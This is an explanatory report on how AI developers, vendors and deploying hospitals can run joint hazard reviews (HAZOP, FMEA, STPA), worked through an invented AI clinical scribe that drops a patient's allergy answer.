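# Joint safety reviews between AI developers and the firms that deploy their systems

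## What a joint safety review is and who takes part

In a joint safety review, a system's supplier and its customer carry out a structured examination of hazards and end by assigning duties. Chemical plants have used versions of it for decades because the engineers who design a plant and the staff who run it know different things about how it can go wrong. Knowledge of AI products is similarly divided. A hospital that buys software built on another firm's language model hasn't seen the model's training or most of its tests, and the firm that trained the model has never observed a clinic at work.

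Here, a hazard is a state of the system or its use that can lead to harm. International safety standards define it more broadly as a "potential source of harm", a wording that the Institution of Engineering and Technology's guide *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) takes from ISO/IEC Guide 51. The narrower definition suits a review better because people can prevent or notice a specific state, such as "an approved note omits the patient's allergy". The broader definition also covers the language model itself, but reviewers can't act on that. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safeguard is a measure that prevents a hazard, detects it or limits the harm.

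The developer trains and supplies the AI model. The vendor builds a product on that model and sells it, so it is both the developer's customer and a supplier to others. The deployer uses the finished system in its own work or service. Other texts use these names differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the vendor a "deployer" and the deployer a "user", while the EU's AI Act uses "deployer" in the same sense as this report. When people from the three organisations meet, they can easily use the same word for different firms.

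### The hospital and its scribe

This report uses one invented example throughout. A hospital uses an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A vendor built the scribe on a developer's language model. A clinician has to check each note before it enters the patient's record. The vendor has contracts with both the hospital and the developer, but the hospital and the developer have no contract with each other.

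*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on such products, divides the path from speech to record into five steps. Responsibility for them falls to the three organisations as follows.

1. A microphone in the hospital's consulting room captures the conversation.
2. The vendor's speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript that labels each speaker.
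3. The developer's model drafts a note from the transcript, following the vendor's instructions and template, and sometimes drawing on the existing record.
4. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and approves it.
5. The approved note passes into the hospital's record system.

The developer's staff know how the model tends to handle text with gaps and when a new version will replace the current one. The vendor's staff know what instructions the model receives, which sounds the software filters out, and what the clinician sees on the screen. The hospital's staff know how long appointments last, whether doctors approve notes one at a time or in a batch at the end of the day, and who later acts on a note without having met the patient. Reed and colleagues describe this division of knowledge in general terms and conclude that no single actor in the chain has all the information.

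A hospital without access to the model behind an AI scribe cannot easily make up for that by testing. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study in one American medical group, notes that the models are proprietary, so outside evaluators have to rely on measurements of the output. The developer's engineers, in turn, lack the knowledge of the clinic needed to catch some errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* gives examples from a clinic with Dutch-language notes, where a scribe turned the drug name pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care". Any reader would catch that error. But the same clinic also found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had described past cancer treatment to the cardiologist. The line reads like normal medical prose, and it takes someone who knows the clinic to see that it doesn't belong in a cardiologist's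 note.

### How separate reviews miss a hazard

Each organisation can examine its own part. In England, the health service already expects this of suppliers and hospitals. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the supplier completes one set of safety documents, and the hospital completes another and asks to see the supplier's. These documents matter all the more because some AI scribes fall outside medical device regulation altogether, as NHS England and the medicines regulator confirmed in July in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

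Suppose a doctor asks a patient about an allergy to penicillin, and the patient answers "mm-hm". O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition frequently misrecognises or drops such short replies. Here it drops the reply, so the model receives a transcript in which the question has no answer and drafts a note that does not mention allergies. The doctor reads the draft that evening, after eleven other patients, finds it fluent and accurate, and approves it. Months later, a colleague relies on the note and prescribes penicillin.

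This system could have passed three separate reviews. The developer compares notes with transcripts, and everything in this note appears in the transcript. The vendor measures the share of words that the software gets wrong. One lost reply in a 2,000-word consultation adds 0.05 percentage points to that share, and O'Kane and colleagues put the benchmark for professional human transcribers at around 6%. The vendor's file lists the clinician's check as the safeguard against any remaining errors. The hospital relies on the same check, since its doctors know their patients and can correct what is wrong. But because nothing in the note is wrong, the doctor has to notice that something is missing, and O'Kane and colleagues found in simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard to identify for this reason.

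The clinician's check is useful. The same review cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. But the check has limits that only the hospital can see. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, or 54 minutes for twelve patients. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at a Californian hospital system who used a scribe in the summer of 2024. The physicians assessed 356 drafts and reported omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. They thought 5.3% of the drafts held an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. In a separate set of 960 notes, 14.9% went through with no edits. Physicians may still have read the unedited notes carefully, those in the study were volunteers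 judging drafts of their own consultations, and the products have changed since 2024. Still, a vendor that writes "the clinician checks the note" in its safety file is making an assumption about how clinicians at another organisation work.

Official guidance does not fill this in. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes and found that those written directly about scribes treat the clinician's check as the central safeguard, while leaving the time and method for it largely unspecified. (A single researcher did the coding, so another reader might sort some passages differently.)

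Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk created higher up the chain may stay unknown to the organisation running the system. A firm may keep what it knows to itself, most likely for commercial reasons; it may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from the interaction of several firms' technologies and appear only in use. Their work, which Microsoft helped to fund, is a legal argument and does not measure how often each of these happens. The IET makes the last point about complex engineered systems generally, warning that behaviour arising from the interaction of parts can lead to accidents that formal analysis did not identify.

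Written disclosures can only partly replace a joint review, because the vendor has to guess what is worth disclosing. It might not mention that its software drops short replies, since a lost "mm-hm" looks trivial to anyone who does not know how often patients answer the allergy question that way. If the vendor did disclose this, the hospital could work out the rest alone, so a hospital that cannot get its suppliers to meet should still ask for such disclosures.

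### The stages of a review

The sequence below mostly follows the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), an Australian guide for hazardous plants. The guide assumes a single facility whose designers and operators meet, and this report extends it to three separate firms.

The parties first agree on the scope of the review, which is the product, version, clinics and functions it covers. For a scribe, the functions need careful definition because NHS England warns that users can, even unintentionally, instruct the software to produce things beyond its intended purpose, meaning the use stated by the supplier. The scope also determines who attends. The Australian guide suggests five to eight people, including design engineers and operating staff, with at least one person who has the authority to approve expensive changes. The chair should know the method well and be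 independent of the operator. Here the chair is the facilitator, who leads the sessions and has no responsibility for the design under review. For the scribe, a workable group would be an engineer from the developer, a designer and a safety specialist from the vendor, two clinicians, the hospital's safety officer, someone who runs the record system, and the facilitator.

Next, the group agrees on a description of the system. Chemical engineers use detailed piping diagrams; the scribe's group could start from the five steps above and add who controls each, what information passes between them, and when. Disagreements can surface even at this stage. For example, the vendor's diagram may show "clinician reviews note" directly after the consultation, while the clinicians may say that on most days they review notes at six in the evening.

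Then comes the hazard search, for which the group needs a method, so that it covers the whole system and not just the parts people already worry about. Three methods recur in the literature, though published cases of suppliers and customers using them together on AI are scarce:

- Engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team applies set guide words to each part of a design, in the 1960s.
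- FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), a ranked listing of how each part can fail and with what effect, goes back to a procedure that the US military issued in 1949.
- Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a search for unsafe commands and missing feedback, on an accident model that she published in 2004.

Whatever the method, the Australian guide advises the group to find problems first and solve them later, because trying to fix each fault as it comes up will keep the group from reviewing the whole system.

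After that the group assigns duties. In the penicillin case, the vendor might make the software flag questions that have no recorded answer. The hospital might train its doctors to repeat patients' answers aloud ("so you are allergic to penicillin"), and the developer might supply test results on how the model handles transcripts with gaps. Each duty needs a responsible organisation and a named person. The group enters it in a hazard log, a running record of hazards, safeguards, owners and remaining risk. The New South Wales Department of Planning also wants existing safeguards recorded where no further action is necessary, so that nobody later removes one without knowing why it is there. A vendor could make that mistake when tidying up its screen design.

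Follow-up means checking that people have done what they agreed to do. The Australian guide calls for a timetable, the current status of each action and the names of those responsible.

Finally, the parties review the system again after a change. Railway rules are the strictest about this. The EU railway agency's *Clarification note on safe integration* (ERA, 2022) says a risk assessment must follow whenever somebody adds a new element to a system or modifies an existing one, regardless of how significant the change is. The underlying law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), also aims to make it easier for railway organisations to exchange safety information, so that they can manage safety where their systems meet. AI products change often and sometimes invisibly. Atiku cites an English testing report in which the accuracy of suppliers' scribes was "not consistent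 over time" because the suppliers regularly updated the underlying algorithms. In its July letter, NHS England accordingly told hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including when the AI model changes. A hospital can also alter the system without changing the software, for example by shortening appointments or opening a clinic where most conversations go through an interpreter. Repeating the entire review each time would be hard to sustain, so the parties have to decide beforehand how much of it to repeat after each kind of change.

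### Audits, red-teaming, purchasing checks and negotiation

Organisations that buy and sell AI systems already do several things that resemble a joint safety review. These differ from a joint review in who takes part, what the participants examine and what they produce.

| Activity | Who takes part | What they examine | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety review | Supplier and customer, with a facilitator | How the system and its use could lead to harm | Hazards, with safeguards and an owner for each |
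| Audit | An independent auditor, with staff who answer questions | Whether practice matches existing requirements | Findings of compliance or breach |
| Red-teaming | Testers who act as attackers or careless users | What the system does under deliberate provocation | Examples of failures and the inputs that caused them |
| Purchasing checks | The customer, using the supplier's evidence | Whether the product meets the buyer's conditions | A decision to buy, to refuse or to ask for more |
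| Contract negotiation | Lawyers and commercial staff on both sides | Price, service levels and liability | A binding agreement |

Each of these processes would handle the penicillin case differently. Red-teamers might discover that the model skips unanswered questions, but they would not know how tired the reader is. A purchasing team would ask for the vendor's accuracy figures and safety documents, as NHS England recommends, and would find nothing wrong with either. A year later, an auditor could establish that doctors had stopped repeating answers aloud, but only if someone had already required them to do so. The New South Wales Department of Planning also schedules its hazard audits for the years of operation, well after the design-stage study. Negotiators would settle who compensates the patient. NHS England advises hospitals to set out roles, responsibilities and liability in their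 contracts, so negotiation can turn a review's results into obligations. However, the people who draft the liability clause have usually never seen a draft note with a missing answer.

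## HAZOP: asking how each step can depart from its intent

In a HAZOP, a team states what one part of a system should do, then looks for ways it could do something else. The method came from ICI, where in 1964 three people spent three full days a week for four months going through the drawings of a planned phenol plant that its designers had pared down to save money. They started with "critical examination", a technique for generating alternatives to an activity, and adapted it to generate deviations, meaning departures from the designer's intent. Whitty and Foord (2009), who have both led many HAZOPs, recount this history in *Is HAZOP Worth All the Effort It Takes?*, though most of the paper is about how the sessions go wrong.

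The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes the main cross-industry standard, IEC 61882. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001) reproduces the first edition word for word. The second edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), has replaced the first. It keeps largely the same procedure and adds some advice on teams and limits.

### Nodes, guide words and records

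The facilitator first divides the design into nodes, such as a length of pipe, a signal or a step in a procedure. Each node should be small enough for the team to say exactly what it is meant to do. Complex or dangerous systems need smaller nodes.

For each node, the team writes down the design intent, which is the range of behaviour the designer wants. Whitty and Foord give the example of a system designed for outside temperatures from −10°C to 50°C. A winter day of −20°C is a deviation, but a summer day of 40°C is not, even though it may be extraordinary. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, finds that teams often skimp on this step by picking parameters such as flow and pressure from a checklist, and probably miss hazards as a result. It recommends writing the intent first and taking the parameters from it.

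The team then combines each parameter with each guide word, so "no" and "flow" give "no flow". The examples below come from BSI's text.

| Guide word | Meaning | In a chemical plant | In a computer-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens | No flow | No data or signal passes |
| More | Too much of something | Higher temperature | Data passes too fast |
| Less | Too little of something | Lower temperature | Data passes too slowly |
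| As well as | The intent happens, and so does something else | Impurities in the material | An extra, spurious signal |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | Part of the fluid arrives | Incomplete data |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Backward flow | "Normally not relevant" |
| Other than | Something different happens instead | Transfer of the wrong material | Incorrect data |
| Early, late | The timing is wrong | Cooling starts too early or too late | The signal arrives too early or too late |

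The team skips combinations that make no sense, such as "no temperature". The facilitator can add guide words before the sessions begin, within reason. Whitty and Foord came across a company with an eight-page list, and in their experience lists like that bore a team and narrow its thinking.

An example in BSI's text shows why the team goes through the combinations one at a time. A plant pumps materials A and B from separate tanks into a reactor, and A must always exceed B or the reactor may explode. The node is the line that carries A. Applying "no" to the material gives "no A". The cause is an empty tank, the consequence is an explosion, and the drawing shows no safeguard. One team member is therefore assigned to consider a low-level alarm on the tank and a trip (an automatic cut-off) that stops pump B. Applying "no" to the transfer also leads to an explosion, but the cause is a stopped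 pump or a blocked line. The tank may still be full, so the level alarm would not sound. This row needs a flow meter on A, with its own trip. A team that chose an alarm as soon as it identified the explosion could easily have missed this second set of causes.

Beginners tend to mix up the columns. If a mechanic fits a gasket of the wrong specification, the wrong gasket is the deviation and a leak is the consequence, but Primatech warns that novices may record the leak as the deviation. In the scribe's penicillin case, the lost "mm-hm" is a cause, the missing allergy is the deviation, and the prescription is the consequence.

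The team also lists the safeguards that already exist. Under BSI's text, finding a safeguard is no reason to stop exploring the hazard. Without this rule, the team reviewing the scribe would quickly close nearly every row by citing the clinician's check of the note. If the safeguards are inadequate, the team records an action and the person responsible for it.

A team can record every combination it considered, or only those that revealed a problem. The New South Wales Department of Planning considers the shorter form adequate in most cases. BSI treats it as a minimum, since nobody can tell from it how thorough the study was, and a later team may cover the same ground again. For three firms with separate contracts, the full record is probably worth the extra work. If harm later comes from a combination the team dismissed, the firms can look up who supplied the information behind that decision,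 though their lawyers may prefer the short form for the same reason.

### Who attends and what they bring

When a contractor has designed the system, BSI's text calls for people from both the contractor and the client. Neither firm can complete a row alone, because the team has to trace each deviation back to its causes and forward to its consequences. The designer explains how the deviation could arise and how the system would respond, and the user explains what would follow in practice.

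Chemical projects often involve a third firm, the licensor, which owns the process and licenses others to use it. Under Red-Bag's HAZOP procedure, the licensor's representatives take part when appropriate. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) notes that the second edition of the IEC standard also allows suppliers and manufacturers on the team. The scribe's developer is in a position similar to a licensor's.

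| Party | Typical members for a plant | Counterparts for the scribe | What the scribe's group needs from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Operations manager, operator, maintenance engineer | Two clinicians, the safety officer, someone who runs the record system | The procedure for checking notes, clinic timetables, incident reports |
| Contractor | Design, process, electrical and instrument engineers | The vendor's designer and safety specialist | Data-flow and timing diagrams, screen designs, the note template |
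| Licensor | A specialist in the licensed process | The developer's engineer | The model version, test results on incomplete transcripts, planned replacement dates |
| None of these | Study leader and recorder | Facilitator and recorder | Scope, list of nodes, guide words, blank worksheets |

Counting a recorder, the scribe's group has nine members. Lihou's *Hazard & Operability Studies (2 of 2)* sets nine as the upper limit and about six as the ideal, and advises balancing contractor and client so that neither side feels outnumbered. Safety Solutions' *Standard HAZOP Prep List* (2019) adds that attendees need enough authority to make decisions in their role, and that client, contractor and consultant should not duplicate one another's roles. Whitty and Foord have had to lead meetings of more than 25 people, all of whom expected to take part. Such meetings break up into three or four smaller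 ones.

Whitty and Foord also insist that operators attend ("boiler suits not three piece suits"), and they have seen people withhold what they knew because of rank. In one session a project manager declared a deviation safe and told the team to move on. The junior staff knew that the safeguards were insufficient, but they were reluctant to speak even after the chairman politely overruled the manager. A hospital that sends its head of digital services instead of a doctor who uses the scribe every day would take a similar risk. So would a vendor that sends a designer from another product, since even a competent engineer struggles to explain the intent of an unfamiliar design.

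The documents need checking before the first session, because a team can apply guide words only to what appears in the system description. If the scribe's diagram leaves out the evening batch of approvals, the group may never discuss it. For existing plants, Whitty and Foord very rarely receive drawings they can trust, and they are especially wary of teams who claim that all their drawings are up to date. A partial remedy, from the second edition of the standard, is to finish with a "common sense check" against a checklist.

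Primatech estimates that a HAZOP takes two hours for a small node and two to four for a medium one. At those rates, the scribe's five steps would take ten to twenty hours. *Risk Assessment*, a set of university lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, limits each session to two hours, which would mean five to ten meetings. These figures are for chemical plants, so they are only a rough guide to the time a software review would need.

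BSI's text requires the organisation, before the study begins, to put someone with enough authority in charge of implementing the recommendations, because the facilitator usually lacks it. Each open question gets a number and the name of the person who must answer it. The team agrees on the final report or records why it could not. In Haugen and Rausand's procedure, the whole team then meets again to class each action as complete, in progress, or incomplete and awaiting information. After engineers revise the design, the project manager should consider another session to look for hazards the revisions have introduced.

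Red-Bag normally counts carrying out the actions as part of the study, while BSI's text generally leaves it to the project manager. The scribe has no single project manager, and the hospital cannot instruct the vendor's engineers, let alone the developer's. Each firm would have to name its own person to manage the actions, and the hospital would depend on the vendor to follow up with the developer.

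### Bought-in units and the black-box assumption

Chemical companies buy many of their machines as packages, such as a compressor that arrives with its own controls. Buyers tend to treat a package as a black box, assuming that the maker has already dealt with the safety problems because it has built many of them.

The maker of a machine has often already found its faults. But a rare accident may not have happened yet, and earlier customers may have fixed a fault on site without telling the maker. The maker also may not have studied the plant around the machine. If the machine stops suddenly, for example, it could send pressure back into the pipes that feed it.

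Process engineers therefore put packages through a HAZOP too. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Hazard and operability analysis* describes sessions in which the chairman and the operating staff raise concerns and the maker's representatives answer them. At least 30% of the team should have had no direct part in the design. The questions can be as mundane as whether staff can vent a machine at start-up and drain it for maintenance, an example from Processing Magazine's *HAZOP and CHAZOP for Packages, Machineries & Equipment in Processing Industries*. Where a contractor has supplied the control system as a package, the New South Wales Department of Planning considers a separate study of it particularly valuable, and does not regard the plant's HAZOP as complete until somebody has reviewed those controls.

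Much depends on whom the maker sends. Some representatives know thoroughly how a machine normally runs but can't say how it responds to a blocked outlet. Sending the questions in advance helps, as does asking for someone who knows the design limits.

The scribe is a package with another package inside it. A hospital could send the vendor questions like these:

- What does the draft look like when part of the recording is missing or two people talk at once?
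- Which languages, accents and kinds of consultation did the vendor leave out of its tests?
- What does the clinician see when the developer's model does not respond?
- Which tests does the vendor repeat when the developer replaces the model?
- What have other hospitals changed, in their templates or their working habits, after something went wrong?

The last question is easy to forget, but it is the one that could reveal fixes earlier customers quietly made. The vendor would have to pass some of the other questions on to the developer.

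Commercial terms can spoil such a session. Whitty and Foord describe contracts under which the client pays for changes that come out of an earlier design review, while the contractor pays for those that come out of the HAZOP. A client who spots a defect at the design review therefore has a reason to keep quiet about it until the HAZOP. To counter this, the two facilitators make the team work forward from each deviation, so that nobody can start from a change they want and think up a deviation to justify it.

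Makers respond defensively by offering to add the recommended feature at extra cost and warning that they can no longer guarantee the reliability of a non-standard unit. In Whitty and Foord's worst case, two days were spent on a standard diesel engine. They find that the conflict usually arises because the study takes place after the maker has fixed its design, and they prefer to settle these issues during preparation.

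The maker's warning is sometimes justified, because some of the evidence from standard units doesn't apply to a modified one. If the vendor rewrites the scribe's instructions for one hospital, accuracy figures from other hospitals no longer describe that hospital's product. But software vendors, unlike the maker of a diesel engine, can often make the same change for all their customers and test it once.

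### Equipment, procedures and the clinician's check

A HAZOP of a procedure follows people's actions one step at a time, whereas a HAZOP of equipment follows material or data through a design. Haugen and Rausand keep the rest of the method the same and list further guide words for procedures, including "step omitted", "unclear", "incorrect information" and "step unsuccessful". The last covers a step that is likely to fail because it is too demanding for the person doing it.

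BSI's text includes a worked example of a procedure for making a safety-critical plastic part. An operator weighs out powder and colourant, mixes them, and later adds half a kilogram of hardener. If the operator takes too much powder, the colour will be wrong, and the team's action is to remind operators to weigh accurately. Too much hardener is far more serious, because the part becomes brittle and may fail catastrophically. The team judges the existing safeguard, a weekly check of the weighing, to be inadequate. Its action is to look into buying hardener in pre-weighed bags, to remove the chance of error rather than rely on operators' care.

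This example is a better model than the newer one in the second edition, which covers the use of train horns in a stabling yard. IEC presents the newer example as an improvement, but Primatech criticises it for confusing guide words with deviations and recommends the older one.

A clinician who checks a draft is carrying out a step in a procedure, so a procedure HAZOP fits. An equipment HAZOP would find ways for the draft to be wrong, but it could easily miss the possibility that the clinician has no time to read it. The draft is data, however, and the ordinary guide words suit it well, so the node where it reaches the clinician needs both kinds of HAZOP.

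### One node of the scribe

Suppose the group agrees on this intent for the node: "Before the next patient comes in, the scribe shows the clinician a draft that records everything clinically relevant in the consultation and nothing else. The draft enters the record only after the clinician has compared it with what she remembers, corrected it and approved it." The node has two elements, the draft and the check. Part of the worksheet might read as follows, with a named person added for each action.

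| Guide word and element | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action and owner | Needs knowledge from two parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Part of (draft) | The draft omits a penicillin allergy | Speech recognition drops "mm-hm" | A colleague prescribes penicillin | Clinician's check | Vendor: print "allergies: no answer recorded". Hospital: doctors repeat answers aloud | **Yes**: vendor, hospital |
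| 2. As well as (draft) | The draft reports a clear chest, though nobody examined it | The template has an examination heading, and the model fills it | A later doctor wrongly rules out pneumonia | Clinician's check | Vendor: leave unsupported headings blank. Developer: test consultations without an examination | **Yes**: developer, vendor, hospital |
| 3. Reverse (draft) | The draft denies chest pain that the patient reported | The transcript has "no" in place of a mumbled "mm" | Nobody investigates the pain | Clinician's check | Vendor: link each symptom to its place in the recording. Hospital: list the symptoms that matter most | **Yes**: vendor, hospital |
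| 4. No (draft) | No draft appears | The vendor's service is down | The consultation has no note | Clinician sees the blank screen | Hospital: doctors type notes during outages | No: hospital |
| 5. Other than (draft) | The draft lands in another patient's record | The doctor opens the next record while the scribe is still drafting | Two records are wrong | Patient's name above the draft | Vendor: tie each draft to the record that was open when recording began | **Yes**: vendor, hospital |
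| 6. Late (check) | The doctor reads the draft at six in the evening | Appointments are short, and the software lets drafts pile up | The doctor no longer remembers what is missing | None | Hospital: leave time after each consultation. Vendor: show waiting drafts before a new recording | **Yes**: vendor, hospital |
| 7. Step omitted (check) | The doctor approves the draft unread | The screen has an "approve all" button | Every error in the draft enters the record | None | Vendor: remove the button. Hospital: compare a sample of notes with recordings | **Yes**: vendor, hospital |

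The physicians whom Taylor and colleagues followed reported both omissions and inventions like those in rows 1 and 2. In row 2, the developer knows how readily the model fills an empty heading, the vendor knows that the template contains one, and the hospital knows that a later doctor will take "chest clear" as a finding. The hospital can review row 4 alone, because its doctors need a fallback whatever caused the outage.

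The group included row 3 even though the example table in BSI's standard marks "reverse" as normally irrelevant for computer-based systems. That makes sense for a signal, but a clinical note consists of statements, and one lost or added "no" turns a statement into its opposite.

### Where the method falls short

The group could fill in this table only because it had agreed on an intent, and even that wording leaves room for dispute. Two cardiologists may disagree on whether a patient's remark about poor sleep is "clinically relevant". If it is, a draft without it contains a deviation; if not, the scribe worked as intended. Whitty and Foord have sat through long discussions of this kind about plants with an unclear design intent. (It is a harder question whether anyone can state the intent of a language model precisely enough.)

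HAZOP also needs a settled design. According to BSI's text, the best time for the study is just before the designers freeze the design, when they can give meaningful answers to the team's questions. Clients have repeatedly asked Whitty and Foord to study unfinished designs, which often produced a long list of trivial actions. Late changes are expensive, though, and Haugen and Rausand call the usual timing a compromise between influencing the design and having enough of it to study. A scribe's design may not stay settled for long. BSI's text calls for an assessment of each change and for periodic reviews to catch "creeping change", which builds up from alterations too small to prompt a review of their own.

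A more basic problem is combinations of failures, such as the penicillin case. Row 1 does no harm if the doctor reads the draft at once and remembers the patient's answer, and row 6 does no harm if the draft is complete. The patient is in danger when both happen, and the original cause lies in another node, the speech recognition. A HAZOP team examines nodes one by one. It can trace the implications of a deviation from one node to the next, but according to BSI's text, "in practice this is frequently not done". The second edition omits that remark and requires teams to follow causes and consequences across the whole system, but warns that they may still miss some where the parts are highly interlinked.

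Teams can compensate in a few ways. Primatech recommends "global nodes", which represent the whole process or one aspect of it, partly because an accident may have causes in several places. The scribe's group could add a node that runs from the conversation to the later prescription, and examine rows 1, 2 and 3 there, assuming that rows 6 and 7 have also occurred. For particular combinations, BSI's text suggests fault tree analysis, in which analysts start from an accident and work back to the sets of failures that could produce it. It also advises against relying on HAZOP alone for a complex system, because no study is guaranteed to find every hazard. Where a HAZOP shows that safety depends heavily on one component, BSI's text suggests following up with an FMEA of that component, and the scribe's speech recognition would be an obvious candidate.

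## Failure-mode analysis and control-structure analysis

An FMEA of the scribe's speech recognition would start with that one component and rank the ways it can fail. In STPA, the team instead starts with the harm it wants to prevent, then looks for decisions by people or software that could cause it.

### One row of an FMEA

An FMEA team starts with a part's function and identifies the ways the part can fail to perform it, called failure modes. For each one, the team records the effect, the cause, and the current controls, meaning whatever already prevents the cause or catches the failure. FIU (2012), a set of lecture slides from Florida International University, suggests a team of five to seven people that includes outside suppliers.

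For the scribe's speech recognition, one row might read:

- **Function:** turn everything the doctor and patient say into text.
- **Failure mode:** the transcript lacks a short reply, such as "mm-hm".
- **Effect:** the note omits a penicillin allergy, and a colleague prescribes penicillin.
- **Cause:** a noise filter removes short, quiet sounds.
- **Current control:** the clinician's check of the draft.

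Next come three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) rates how bad the effect is, and occurrence (O) rates how often the failure happens. Detection (D) is easy to misread because a high score is bad: 10 means that people will almost certainly not notice the failure in time. The traditional method multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = S × O × D

Suppose the team gives the lost reply a severity of 9, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 4. Its RPN is 9 × 3 × 4 = 108.

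### Equal numbers for unequal risks

Suppose the software also misspells the names of family doctors, so some letters go to the wrong practice and arrive a few days late. This happens nearly every day, but staff usually notice. The team scores it 4 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 3 for detection, so its RPN is also 108 (4 × 9 × 3). A team that ranked failures by RPN would give a late letter the same priority as a possibly fatal prescription.

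Quality Digest (2020) gives a starker pair from manufacturing, two defects whose scores both multiply to 240. Inspectors nearly always catch the first (10, 8 and 3), but it can kill a customer if it gets through. The second (3, 8 and 10) mostly reaches customers and annoys them slightly.

The trouble lies in the multiplication. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the scores only put failures in order. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2, but nothing makes it twice as bad, so the product of three such scores has no clear meaning. Drawing on earlier work by Bowles, they list some odd results:

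- Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN. The next one below 1,000 is 900.
- Many different combinations give the same number. An RPN of 72 can come from 24 of them. (For 108 there are 15, with severities from 2 to 9.)
- A one-point change can matter a lot or a little. Raising severity from 3 to 4 when the other scores are both 8 adds 64 to the RPN. Raising it from 8 to 9 when the others are 3 and 8 adds only 24, although the harm is much worse.

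Carmakers knew about the problem for years. Quality Digest describes an older rule that required teams to look at any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. The American industry's manual, AIAG (2008), already suggested that teams not use the RPN as their primary measure of risk.

### Action priorities

In 2019 two trade bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and the VDA in Germany, replaced the RPN in a joint handbook. According to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*, experts from carmakers and their direct suppliers developed the handbook. Teams still give the same three scores, but they look up the combination in a table that assigns a high, medium or low action priority. Severity counts most, followed by occurrence and then detection. SAE International (2021) has since added the method to its own FMEA standard.

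When the priority is high, the team must either recommend better controls or write down why the current ones are acceptable, according to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a guide from the software company Relyence. If the team decides to do nothing, the risk and the priority stay the same, according to AIAG (2020), a list of corrections to the handbook.

The tables still require judgement because the priority depends on all three scores. Even a failure with a severity of 9 can get a low priority if the team considers it rare and easy to catch. For the lost "mm-hm", the detection score of 4 reflects the vendor's confidence in the clinician's check. The hospital's doctors, who approve twelve notes at six in the evening, might score it 8. With the same software, the RPN would then double to 216, and the action priority could also change.

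The scores therefore have to come from different firms. The vendor can measure how often the software drops a reply, but the hospital knows better how much harm an unrecorded allergy can do and whether a doctor would notice the gap.

### Linking one firm's FMEA to another's

Car parts pass through several firms before they reach a driver, and each firm analyses its own part. The firms can link these analyses in a failure chain, in which a failure at one level causes a failure at the next. The scribe's chain might look like this:

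| Part of the system | Cause | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (vendor) | A noise filter removes short sounds | The transcript lacks the patient's answer | The draft omits the allergy |
| Drafting (developer and vendor) | The transcript lacks the patient's answer | The draft omits the allergy | The doctor approves an incomplete note |
| Checking (hospital) | The draft omits the allergy | The doctor approves an incomplete note | A colleague prescribes penicillin |

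The failure mode in each row is also the effect in the row above and the cause in the row below, where those rows exist. If two firms describe the same event differently, or a supplier lists an effect that its customer has never considered, the rows do not match and the firms know which entries to discuss.

VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) describes the handbook's seven-step process: planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. Customers and suppliers work together to describe the structure, trace the effects of failures and choose improvements. A manufacturer also rates how severe a failure would be for its own plant, the plant that receives the part and the end user, as far as it knows them. An AI scribe's vendor could do the same for itself, the hospital and the patient.

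The joint handbook also spared suppliers some confusion. VDA QMC says that firms selling to both European and North American carmakers previously had to score failures with two different sets of tables. An AI vendor with many hospital customers could face a similar problem if each hospital used its own scoring scales.

Some customers review the supplier's finished FMEA instead of holding joint sessions. Carl Carlson, a consultant with 20 years in reliability engineering at General Motors, recommends this for suppliers of higher-risk parts. A qualified person at the customer approves the document or sends it back until it meets the agreed standard. This takes less time, but the supplier has to guess how a failure would affect the customer. A hospital reviewing the vendor's row for the lost reply would need to question the detection score, not just check that it was filled in.

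Another weakness of FMEA that matters for the scribe is that teams can list only the failures they think of. In an English hospital trust, Shebl and colleagues had two teams analyse the use of two antibiotics. Neither team listed failures to give a dose, although these were the most common type in the incident reports that the researchers examined. Review teams should therefore have incident reports and records of past corrections from the start.

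The other weakness of an FMEA is that it does not easily account for harm that occurs while every part does what its maker intended. In the middle row of the chain, for example, the developer's engineers could object that their model did not fail, since the note matched the transcript.

### STPA and accidents without a failure

Car ferries in Washington State once came to a standstill because people could not drive their rental cars off them. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off, as parked cars do on a moving ferry. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses this case, among others, to argue that safe parts can combine into an unsafe system. The device worked, but the problem came from combining it with the ferry crossings, and the rental company knew about the device while the ferry operator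 knew about the crossings.

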